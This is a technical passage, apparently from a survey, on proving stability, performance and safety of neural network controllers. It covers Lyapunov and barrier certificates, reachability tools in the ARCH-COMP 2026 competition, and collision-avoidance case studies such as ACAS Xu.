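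The proof involves the state, every neuron and the command at two successive steps. With four states, 20 neurons and one command, there are 50 variables. The solver's matrix has about 51 rows if the polynomials are quadratic and 1,326 if they are of degree four. With 200 neurons, the row counts are 411 and 84,666. Proofs for hundreds of neurons therefore seem realistic only with quadratic polynomials, or where most of the possible terms can be left out.

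The balancing robot of Detailleur and colleagues has four states: position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt. Its network imitates a model predictive controller, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step and was too slow for the robot's small computer. The motors can receive at most 2 volts, so no controller could recover from every tilt, and the stability certificate must be local. The model assumes gears without play, but the real gears have some. The proof doesn't cover this play, though the hardware tests are evidence that the model is adequate.

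### Mixed-integer programming

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, start with a controller that is known to be stable but takes a lot of computation to run, and check whether a network that imitates it is close enough to be stable too. Integer variables can represent both a ReLU network and a model predictive controller that solves a quadratic program; for the predictive controller, they indicate which constraints are active. An optimiser can then find the state at which the two controllers differ most.

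Suppose the known controller for the drifting plant is $u=2x$, which gives $x_{k+1}=0.9x_k$. If the network's command differs from it by at most 0.05, then

$$|x_{k+1}|\le0.9\,|x_k|+0.005$$

and the state settles within 0.05 of zero. A fixed limit on the error can't prove convergence to zero itself. For that the error has to shrink with the state. If it is never more than half of $|x|$, each step multiplies the state by at most 0.95.

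Schwan and colleagues use the fixed limit with robust predictive controllers, which tolerate a known amount of disturbance. They also give a more direct stability condition that leads to a mixed-integer quadratic program. This condition accepts more networks than an earlier method based on the network's maximum slope, but checking it takes more computation. They applied the method to a DC-DC power converter, which may need a new command within microseconds, making a fast network attractive.

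With this approach, engineers don't have to find a Lyapunov function, but they need a stable controller for the network to imitate. A network trained by reinforcement learning to behave quite differently from that controller would fail the comparison even if it were stable. Smooth functions such as tanh cannot be represented exactly, and every neuron that can switch adds an integer variable. Li and colleagues also point out that sum-of-squares and mixed-integer methods make little use of graphics processors.

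### Learned Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can be a neural network, which can take shapes that a quadratic function can't. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the Lyapunov conditions, so a verifier has to check them afterwards by branch and bound. This works for any plant whose equations the verifier can bound, including equations with trigonometric terms.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a controller $\pi$ and a Lyapunov function together for continuous-time plants with disturbances. If the disturbance enters through a matrix $G$ and its size is at most $\epsilon(x)$, the worst case over all disturbances gives the condition

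$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))+\|\nabla V(x)\,G\|\,\epsilon(x)<0$$

Their networks have a built-in limit on their slope, which implies limits on the second and third derivatives of $V$. These allow much larger boxes. With only a limit on a function's slope, the verifier's error on a box is proportional to the box's width. A limit on the second derivative makes the error proportional to the square of the width, and a limit on the third makes it proportional to the cube. If all constants equal 1, an error of 0.001 requires boxes of width 0.001, about 0.03 or 0.1 respectively, so covering a unit cube in six dimensions takes about $10^{18}$, $10^9$ or $10^6$ boxes.

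The times below are for proving the decrease condition on one desktop graphics processor. The certified share is the fraction of the box of states that the certificate covers.

| System | States | Time | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 72% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 13 seconds | 5.4% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 8 minutes | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | – |

The older solver dReal, which runs on ordinary processors, hadn't finished the cart, quadrotor and arm problems after 4, 6 and 12 hours respectively. α,β-CROWN stopped with numerical or internal errors on the same three problems, so the comparison doesn't measure its speed on them.

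Adding two states multiplied the time by about 40, and adding two more multiplied it by almost 70. The trend is rough because it compares different machines. A quadrotor that moves in all three dimensions has twelve states, and at that rate its proof would take about five years. Wei and colleagues describe high-dimensional systems as a fundamental challenge.

A small certified share partly reflects geometry, because even the largest ellipsoid that fits into a four-dimensional box fills only 31 percent of it. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues compare their 72 percent with 23 percent for a standard linear controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), and 29 percent for an earlier neural method. Much of such a gap can come from the certificate instead of the controller. On a three-state system, the LQR certificate covered 0.12 percent of the box and the learned one 40 percent, but only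 five of 200 LQR runs started from the boundary of the larger region were unstable.

The quadrotor result holds for a small region and very mild wind. The vehicle starts within 40 centimetres horizontally and 30 centimetres vertically of its target, tilted by at most 17 degrees, and the wind can accelerate it by no more than 0.003 m/s², about 0.03 percent of gravity. The proof also leaves out a ball of radius 0.12 around the equilibrium.

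The proof must leave out a ball around the equilibrium if the disturbance persists there, because the state then can't settle at that point. But the state may leave the ball after entering it. With $V=x_1^2+10x_2^2$ and an excluded ball of radius 0.1, $V$ can be as high as 0.1 on the ball's edge, and states with $V=0.1$ can be up to 0.32 from zero. The proof therefore guarantees a final distance of at most 0.32, not 0.1.

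### Training the controller and certificate together

If the verifier finds a state where $V$ rises, engineers can add it to the training data and train again. Counterexample-guided training repeats this process until the verifier finds no more violations.

The tanh loop with command $g\tanh(2x)$ and $V=x^2$ illustrates the process. The goal is to certify all starting states with $|x| \le 0.5$, and training has reached $g=0.6$. The verifier returns the counterexample $x=0.45$, from which the state moves outward. Raising $g$ to 0.63 fixes that state, but the verifier then returns $x=0.5$. At $g=0.66$ it finds no violation, which certifies the region. Because each correction was only just large enough for the latest counterexample, the next one was close by. Training methods therefore usually include a margin. Wei and colleagues, for example, penalise a state if $V$ falls too slowly there,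 not only if it rises. Even so, Schwan and colleagues note that the process can take a lot of computation and may never end.

Certified training works as it does for image classifiers, except that it lowers an upper bound on how much $V$ can rise anywhere in a box of states. Li and colleagues explain that the usual gradient methods work here because the bounds are differentiable.

However, loose bounds can distort the controller. On the box from 0.45 to 0.5, plain interval arithmetic proves a decrease only if $g$ exceeds 1.4, although 0.66 is enough. On the narrower box from 0.49 to 0.5, $g$ only has to exceed 0.8 for the proof to work. Splitting the boxes during training therefore helps, as in the method CT-BaB. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CT-BaB produced the networks in the verification competition's Lyapunov benchmark.

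### Larger regions and safety certificates

Training a function merely to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions doesn't make its region large. Zubov's method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, instead defines a function whose level sets give the whole region of attraction. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, extend it to systems with forbidden states. They follow the trajectory $x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots$ from a starting state and compute

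$$W(x_0)=1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma(x_k)\,\alpha(x_k)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the squared distance from the equilibrium, and $\gamma$ is infinite in forbidden states. The sum is finite exactly when the trajectory converges without entering a forbidden state, so $W<1$ on the safe region of attraction and $W=1$ everywhere else. In the tanh loop, a trajectory that starts just below 0.958 stays near that value for a long time before returning to the equilibrium, so the sum is large and $W$ is close to 1.

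Serry and colleagues train a network to satisfy an equation that determines $W$. The network satisfies it only approximately, so its level sets alone don't prove stability. They therefore use a quadratic function to certify an ellipsoid around the equilibrium, work backwards to states that reach it, and check the conditions on the network with α,β-CROWN or dReal.

Sometimes engineers need to show only that a system avoids dangerous states, not that it converges. They can do this with a barrier function $B$ that is at most zero on all starting states and positive on all dangerous ones. If $B(x)\le0$ always implies $B(g(x))\le0$, the system never reaches a dangerous state. For the tanh loop, $B=|x|-0.9$ proves that a state that starts within 0.9 of zero stays within 0.9 forever. A controller that froze the state would also pass this test, so a barrier function is weaker evidence about control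 than a Lyapunov function.

The competition includes small examples of both kinds of certificate. Its safety certificates for control systems have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The Lyapunov benchmark, based on the 2D quadrotor, has 275 parameters and six inputs, compared with 13,000 parameters for an ACAS Xu network. The Lyapunov benchmark is small partly because a single query contains the controller, the plant and two copies of $V$, one for the present state and one for the next. Each query also covers only a ring of states, $c_1<V(x)<c_2$, so certifying a whole region takes several overlapping rings and a local proof near the equilibrium. The α,β-CROWN team told the organisers that a new way of discarding parts of boxes can more than halve the running time for such problems.

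### When the plant is also a network

That benchmark models the quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the usual equations, so that tools without support for sines and cosines can be used. The resulting proofs are about the approximation, and they hold for the quadrotor only if the approximation error is smaller than the margin by which $V$ falls.

In the tanh loop, the model error that the proof can tolerate depends on the state. At 0.5 the state moves inward by 0.026 per step, so it still moves inward if the model's prediction of the next state is off by less than that. At 0.9 it moves inward by only 0.005. If the model's error can be as large as 0.004 everywhere, the proof covers starting states within about 0.908 of zero instead of 0.958, and shows only that the state ends up within about 0.04 of zero.

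For the quadrotor, a verifier could bound the error by comparing the network with the known equations. If the equations are unknown and engineers learned the plant model from measurements, they have no exact model to compare it with. They can estimate the error from further measurements, but the stability claim then depends on a statistical bound and on the measurement conditions.

In some cases engineers can prove stability directly from data. *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the plant's matrices in a sector-bound proof with recorded states and commands, and demonstrates the method on a four-state model of a car's sideways motion. The method assumes that the plant is linear, that the measurements contain no noise, and that the data are varied enough. Under these assumptions, five suitable measurements exactly determine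 the matrices of a plant with four states and one command. The method therefore still needs a model, although engineers don't have to write it down. The guarantee as stated doesn't apply when the sensors are noisy.

### Random disturbances

The worst-case approach of Wei and colleagues requires a firm limit on the disturbance. If the disturbance is random and has no such limit, engineers can prove only that the state converges with some probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, require $V$ to fall on average instead of every time. If this holds wherever $V(x)<c$, except at the equilibrium, then from a starting state $x_0$ in that set

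$$P(\text{the state stays in the set and converges})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{V(x_0)}{c}$$

The state can leave the set only if $V$ rises from $V(x_0)$ to $c$. Since the expected value of $V$ never increases, the probability of this is at most $V(x_0)/c$, just as a gambler playing a fair game has at most a one in ten chance of turning 10 coins into 100. Su and colleagues train a network to represent $V$ using a stochastic version of Zubov's method. They check the conditions on $V$ with dReal, and use a separate proof based on a quadratic function near the equilibrium.

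The bound is often weak. Take $V=x^2$ and $c=0.9$, with noise mild enough for the condition to hold. The guaranteed probability of success is then 96 percent for a start at 0.2 and 72 percent for a start at 0.5, even if the true probabilities are almost 100 percent. To guarantee a failure probability of one in a billion, the state would have to start within 0.00003 of zero. A function that rises more steeply towards the edge of the set can give a better bound, if it still falls on average as the system runs.

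The theorem also assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. This assumption suits errors that grow with the state, such as an uncertain actuator gain, but not wind, which disturbs an aircraft even in level flight. Under Gaussian noise of constant strength, the state never settles and will almost certainly leave any bounded region eventually, so a useful guarantee has to cover a specified length of time.

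## Bounds on performance over time

A stable loop can still perform badly. The F-15 stayed stable with its faulty coefficients in 1999 but overshot in pitch. A stable controller can also return to its target too slowly, settle some distance away from it, or waste fuel on commands that cancel each other.

In the tanh loop, $\dot x=x-\tanh(2x)$, the state returns to zero from any start within 0.958 of zero. It falls to 0.1 in about 2.0 seconds from 0.5, but takes 4.8 seconds from 0.9 and 7.2 from 0.95. If a steady wind adds 0.1 to $\dot x$, the state settles at 0.103 instead of zero. If the wind adds more than about 0.27, the state grows without bound.

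### Worst-case bounds

A worst-case performance bound holds for every starting state and disturbance in a stated set. Engineers mostly use these four:

| Bound | What it limits | Ways to certify it for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | The largest distance between the output and its desired value, including overshoot | Reachable sets, comparison with a reference model |
| Settling time | The time after which the error stays within a given band | Reachable sets, a Lyapunov function that falls at a known rate |
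| L2 gain | The total squared error relative to the total squared disturbance | Matrix inequalities, sum-of-squares programming, branch and bound |
| Extra cost | Fuel, error or another cost, relative to an optimal controller | Worst-case distance from a predictive controller |

A Lyapunov proof bounds the settling time if it includes a decay rate. In the discrete tanh loop with steps of 0.1 seconds, $V=x^2$ falls by at least 10 percent per step from any start within 0.5 of zero. For $x$ to shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, $V$ must fall by a factor of 25, which the proof guarantees within 31 steps, though the loop takes only 20.

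The L2 gain is useful when a disturbance never stops. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) explains that convergence to an equilibrium may then be impossible to guarantee, so engineers limit the effect of the disturbance instead. For a loop that starts at rest, with disturbance $d_k$ and error $e_k$, the L2 gain is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$\sum_{k}\|e_k\|^2\ \le\ \gamma^2\sum_{k}\|d_k\|^2$$

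To prove such a bound, engineers look for a storage function $V$ that is zero at rest, is never negative, and satisfies

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\ \le\ \gamma^2\|d_k\|^2-\|e_k\|^2$$

Adding up this inequality over all steps gives the bound. In continuous time, $dV/dt$ replaces the difference. For the tanh loop with a disturbance, $\dot x=x-\tanh(2x)+d$, the controller's gain is at least 1.52 while $|x|\le0.5$. With $V=cx^2$ and $c=1/0.52$,

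$$\frac{dV}{dt}\ \le\ -2x^2+2c\,xd\ \le\ c^2d^2-x^2$$

so the L2 gain from disturbance to state is at most $c$, about 1.9. The proof holds for disturbances up to 0.26, which can't push the state past 0.5.

This bound limits the total squared error but barely constrains the peak. For a disturbance of 0.1 lasting ten seconds, the bound allows an error of 0.5 for almost one and a half seconds, but the actual error never exceeds 0.103.

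For larger networks, *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) uses sum-of-squares programming to find the storage function. In 2024, Junnarkar and colleagues used matrix inequalities to enforce an L2 gain during training. Their 2026 method checks the storage inequality with α,β-CROWN and checks that the state stays in the region where the inequality holds. They report certified regions up to 78 times larger than with matrix inequalities alone.

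### Comparison with a trusted controller

Schwan and colleagues compute the largest difference between a network's commands and those of a predictive controller to prove stability. This difference can also bound how much worse the network performs than the controller.

In the earlier example with the drifting plant, the trusted controller is $u=2x$ and the network's command differs from it by at most 0.05. Two loops that start from the same state then stay within 0.05 of each other forever. Suppose performance is measured by the sum of $x^2$ over all steps, where lower is better. Starting from 0.5, the trusted controller's total is 1.32, and over 50 steps the network's total can be at most 0.62 (47 percent) higher. This margin keeps growing by 0.0025 per step because the proof doesn't rule out a small permanent offset. The comparison is also only as good as the trusted controller, which is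 at best optimal for its own model and planning horizon.

Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare whole control loops instead of commands. Their reference model is an ideal plant with a proven controller, while the network controls a plant with uncertain dynamics. Both loops start from the same state, so the difference between them starts at zero whatever that state is, which meets the assumption behind L2 gains that a system starts at rest.

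The difference between the two commands has two parts. One is the network's training error on the reference output. The other arises because the network receives a slightly different output, and the mean value theorem expresses it as that difference multiplied by the network's slope at intermediate points. Quadratic constraints then limit both the network and the uncertainty. The method gives a worst-case relative error,

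$$\frac{\|y-\hat y\|_2}{\sqrt{\|y\|_2^2+\|\hat y\|_2^2}}\ \le\ \gamma$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the outputs of the network's loop and the reference loop, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the integral of the squared signal. Zenati and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with one joint and on a simulated Apollo lander.

A small $\gamma$ does not rule out a short, large error. If both outputs stay near 1 for 100 seconds, a $\gamma$ of 5 percent allows an error as large as the signal itself for about half a second. A second bound in the same work limits the peak error divided by the same denominator, which grows with the length of the run. With outputs near 1, a bound of 0.05 allows a peak error of 0.07 over a one-second run and 0.7 over a 100-second run.

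### Reachability analysis

Many requirements name a time and a place, such as "reach the goal within ten seconds without entering this area". Reachability analysis checks them by computing a set that contains every state the loop can occupy at each step:

1. Begin with the set of starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network can issue from those states.
3. Advance the plant by one control period for all these states and commands, and enclose the result in a new set.
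4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the required time.

If none of the sets touches the forbidden area, no trajectory does. If a set does touch it, the loop may still be safe, because the sets also contain states that no trajectory reaches.

The simplest version uses plain intervals, and it fails quickly. In the discrete tanh loop, starting states between 0.4 and 0.5 give commands between 0.664 and 0.762. The computed interval for the next state, $1.1x-0.1u$, is then 0.364 to 0.484, while the true range is 0.374 to 0.474. As in the hand-worked network, the interval is too wide because it ignores a dependence, in this case the command's dependence on the state. After ten steps the true range has shrunk to 0.174 to 0.247, but the computed interval is −0.15 to 0.63. After 13 steps the computed interval extends past 0.958, so the analysis can no longer exclude divergence.

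Early closed-loop methods often passed bounds on the network's output to a separate tool for the plant. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that these methods often had large over-approximation errors. Keeping the command as a function of the state reduces these errors. For states $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the command $\tanh(2x)$ stays within 0.0035 of a straight line, and using that line gives a range of next states 0.1006 wide, compared with a true width of 0.1002.

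### The wrapping effect

With two or more state variables, enclosing each set in a box causes another error. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees per step. A square with sides of length 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has sides of length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The next step rotates this larger box, and the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 again. After ten steps the box's sides are 32 times too long and its area is 1,024 times too large, although the true set is still a square of the original size.

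Shorter steps make this worse. A rotation of 5 degrees enlarges the box by a factor of 1.08, but nine such rotations, totaling 45 degrees, enlarge it by a factor of 2.06.

Zonotopes avoid this growth. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

$$\Big\{c+\sum_i\beta_i g_i\ :\ -1\le\beta_i\le1\Big\}$$

The program can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its center $c$ and every generator $g_i$. But each approximation error adds new generators, so the program eventually has to merge some of them, which enlarges the set. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of shared factors, so they can describe curved sets.

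Star sets add linear constraints on the factors. They can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting the set where the neuron switches. Each split can double the number of sets, so tools often use a single, looser set instead.

A Taylor model expresses the present state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the remaining error. It works very well for narrow sets, but Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that the width it can handle is limited, whatever the degree of the polynomial. The limit depends on where the function becomes infinite for complex inputs. For $\tanh(2x)$ that happens at a distance of $\pi/4\approx0.79$ from zero, so a Taylor expansion around zero can't cover the whole stable region of the tanh loop, which reaches 0.958. They instead fit a Chebyshev polynomial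 to the entire set. When degree-ten polynomials were used for $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the true range and the Chebyshev enclosure 1.3 times.

Another remedy is to relate later states directly to the starting state instead of restarting from a box at every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step version concrete reachability. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes computing the entire horizon at once as one-shot reachability. This avoids re-enclosing the set at every step, but the problem grows with each step included.

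*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines both versions in a tool called CLIPPER, which runs the fast concrete version first and uses the symbolic one only where the proof fails. CLIPPER still reports each set as a box. On a model of a unicycle it took 79 seconds, compared with 13 for CORA, which uses zonotopes. The paper suggests that the wrapping effect caused the slowdown. Richer sets such as zonotopes have drawbacks too, since CORA got no result on an airplane model with twelve states, while CLIPPER needed 15 seconds.

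### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for control loops that have neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

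The table gives times in seconds. A plain number means the tool proved the specification, and "violated" means it found a violation. A dash means it did neither, in some cases because nobody submitted a result. The table leaves out VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system with a fixed list of advisories.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
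| Oscillating cart, stay in a box | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Oscillating cart, reach goal (tanh) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Oscillating cart, reach goal (sigmoid) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | violated, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | – | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
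| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 227 (smaller starting set) | – | – | – |

For immrax on attitude control, the competition report lists a violation in its results table but describes a successful proof in the text.

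In the cruise control task, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and their relative speed. The car ahead starts braking towards a deceleration of 2 m/s². For five seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The starting ranges are narrow, with the network's car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and 79 to 100 metres between them.

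All four tools proved this in about three seconds or less, but the property is weak. According to the published equations, a car that never braked would also satisfy it. After five seconds, that car would be about 67 metres behind the car ahead, more than the required 52. It would get too close after about 7 seconds and hit the car ahead after about 10. The benchmark is a reasonable test of the tools, but the proof is poor evidence that the network brakes.

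The navigation results are more encouraging. CORA verified the controller trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points, although both have the same architecture.

A wide starting set can make verification require much more computation. For the quadrotor, positions and velocities each vary by ±0.4, and CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for variations of ±0.004.

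The pole-on-a-cart problem has a settling-time requirement. The cart and pole must be within 0.001 of their targets from 8 to 10 seconds after the start. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 steps. CORA completed the proof with each starting range cut to 40 percent, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume of the set of starting states.

No tool verified the docking task, in which the permitted speed rises with the distance from the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error, since its fastest, closest state has a speed of 0.396 m/s, against a limit of 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach verified the task in 7 seconds when the starting velocities were halved.

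The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools, the four above and NNV. The returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in 2026. The main change was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and on the first oscillating-cart task from 232 seconds to 66. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, so these results provide little evidence about networks that process camera images.

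### Longer times and wider starting sets

A proof that covers five seconds does not cover the sixth, but engineers can sometimes extend it without computing more steps. If the enclosure at some step lies entirely inside the starting set, the same argument applies again from there, and the proof holds for all time. It is also enough for the last enclosure to lie inside a region certified by a Lyapunov function. The tanh loop meets this condition after ten steps, provided the analysis tracks the dependence between state and command.

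Wider starting sets usually require more runs. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 m/s for both cars in steps of 0.2 m/s would take 10,000 runs. At three seconds each, these would take just over eight hours, which is practical. But the benchmark also starts both cars with zero acceleration. Covering a range of starting accelerations, divided into ten intervals for each car, would multiply the time by a hundred.

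### Errors in the plant model

The enclosures contain every trajectory of the model, but the real plant may leave them. The single pendulum shows how much a modelling choice can matter. Three tools proved that its controller meets the specification when the network updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the specification. Akinwande and colleagues also found a violation when they replaced the continuous motion with forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Two of the oscillating-cart specifications also appear to fail in the Euler version, although the competition tools proved them for continuous motion.

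Euler steps can distort the motion. For an undamped oscillation at one radian per second, steps of 0.1 seconds increase the amplitude by 28 percent in five seconds. Xie and Alanwar use a much more accurate Runge–Kutta step and note that a proof can cover the continuous plant if the program adds an enclosure of the remaining error at each step.

The same method works for any model error with a known limit. For the earlier model error of 0.004 per step, the program enlarges each set by 0.004. Near zero, feedback in the tanh loop keeps the accumulated error to about 0.04. If the analysis ignored this feedback, the calculated error would grow to about 4.7 after 50 steps. A fixed allowance per step may represent delays and unmodelled dynamics poorly, so engineers can use the integral quadratic constraints of Yin and colleagues for these instead.

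The competition hardly tests this. Of the tasks in the table, only the unicycle includes an error term, an unknown acceleration of at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treated it as constant over the whole run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies.

When engineers estimate the model error from measurements, conformal prediction can bound it over a whole trajectory. Each recorded run starts from a randomly drawn state, and its score is the largest distance between the measured and predicted states during the run. These scores determine the radius of a tube around the prediction that contains an entire new run with a chosen probability, such as at least 95 percent. Setting a separate margin for each of 50 steps is usually more conservative, because each margin then needs 99.9 percent to reach 95 percent overall. With 999 runs, that means using the largest error recorded at each step.

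Such a tube needs no equations for the plant, but its 95 percent is again only an average, this time over starting states. The tube also applies only to the controller that produced the recorded runs. A retrained network steers the plant through different states, where the model may be less accurate, so engineers have to record new runs.

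## From a verified network to a verified system

A network can meet its specification while the system around it fails. Suppose an aircraft taxies at 5 metres per second along a runway 20 metres wide, and a network estimates its heading from camera images to within the permitted one degree. If the controller steers by heading alone and the estimate is always one degree off in the same direction, the aircraft drifts sideways by 9 centimetres a second. It leaves the runway after about two minutes, although every estimate was within the limit. If the controller also uses the distance from the centreline, the same error may shift the aircraft's path by only about 0.6 metres. Testing the network alone can't show which of these will happen, because that depends on the controller.

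### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu property for a head-on intruder requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. At the speeds the property covers, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at equal altitude they have less than a second before they meet. Even the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves the turning aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally, so a network can satisfy this property without preventing one.

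A violated property isn't necessarily dangerous either. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, but the likely result is an unnecessary turn far from any danger.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters instead of single advisories. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Sensor noise or a slow pilot can't be the cause of a failure under these conditions.

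They first rounded the system's inputs to a grid. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, and a program can run them on each relevant one instead of computing bounds. The search works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small boxes, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each box, compute the states that lead into it after one second of a particular advisory.
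3. Run the networks on those states and keep the ones where they would issue that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the collision can't happen. If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The search usually found such paths within a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one encounter, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is slow and the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. Better turns might also prevent the collision, since even at 100 feet per second, the lowest speed allowed, the aircraft could fly more than 4,000 feet before the fastest intruder arrived.

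In a more worrying case, the system turns back an aircraft that is already moving away from the intruder's path. A third collision may come from how the inputs are encoded. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact. The two directions are almost the same physically but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a robustness proof around one doesn't cover the other.

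Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations for each of two kinds of encounter:

| | Same altitude throughout | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

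Researchers had evaluated the original networks in 1.5 million simulations, which included sensor noise and more realistic manoeuvres than Bak and Tran assumed. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, the same number of simulations with converging altitudes would most likely produce no collisions.

The backward search also proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, so an engineer relying on it has to keep the rounding in the product. The search also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision can fall between checks. The search should still catch most of these, because it also covers the same encounters starting a fraction of a second earlier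 or later.

VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents, is one of the closed-loop benchmarks in ARCH-COMP. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below a descending aircraft, 25 seconds before the two meet horizontally, and their altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. For most advisories, the pilot can choose from a range of accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues report results for the middle acceleration and for the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

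| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how hard the pilot pulls up. At the two higher rates, no network could have met the requirement. According to the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest permitted climb.

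The requirement is also questionable. After ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not a near mid-air collision, and the proofs end before the most dangerous moment.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes the time limit on the safety guarantee by starting from the system. Engineers first prove that any controller that obeys certain rules avoids collisions indefinitely. A verifier then only has to check that the network obeys those rules. For vertical collision avoidance, this check took between 47 and 300 seconds and either proved the network safe or listed all the counterexamples. Here, checking the network alone is enough to establish that the system is safe, because the rules come from a proof about the system.

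### The missing specification for images

Collision-avoidance rules refer to distances and speeds, but no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian or a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz (not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) explain the problem for a taxiing aircraft. To specify the possible inputs, an engineer would have to define every image that looks like a runway.

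The usual robustness proofs are only a proxy for the real requirement. A network could be robust around every image in a test set and still miss a pedestrian in a new image that isn't close to any of them.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

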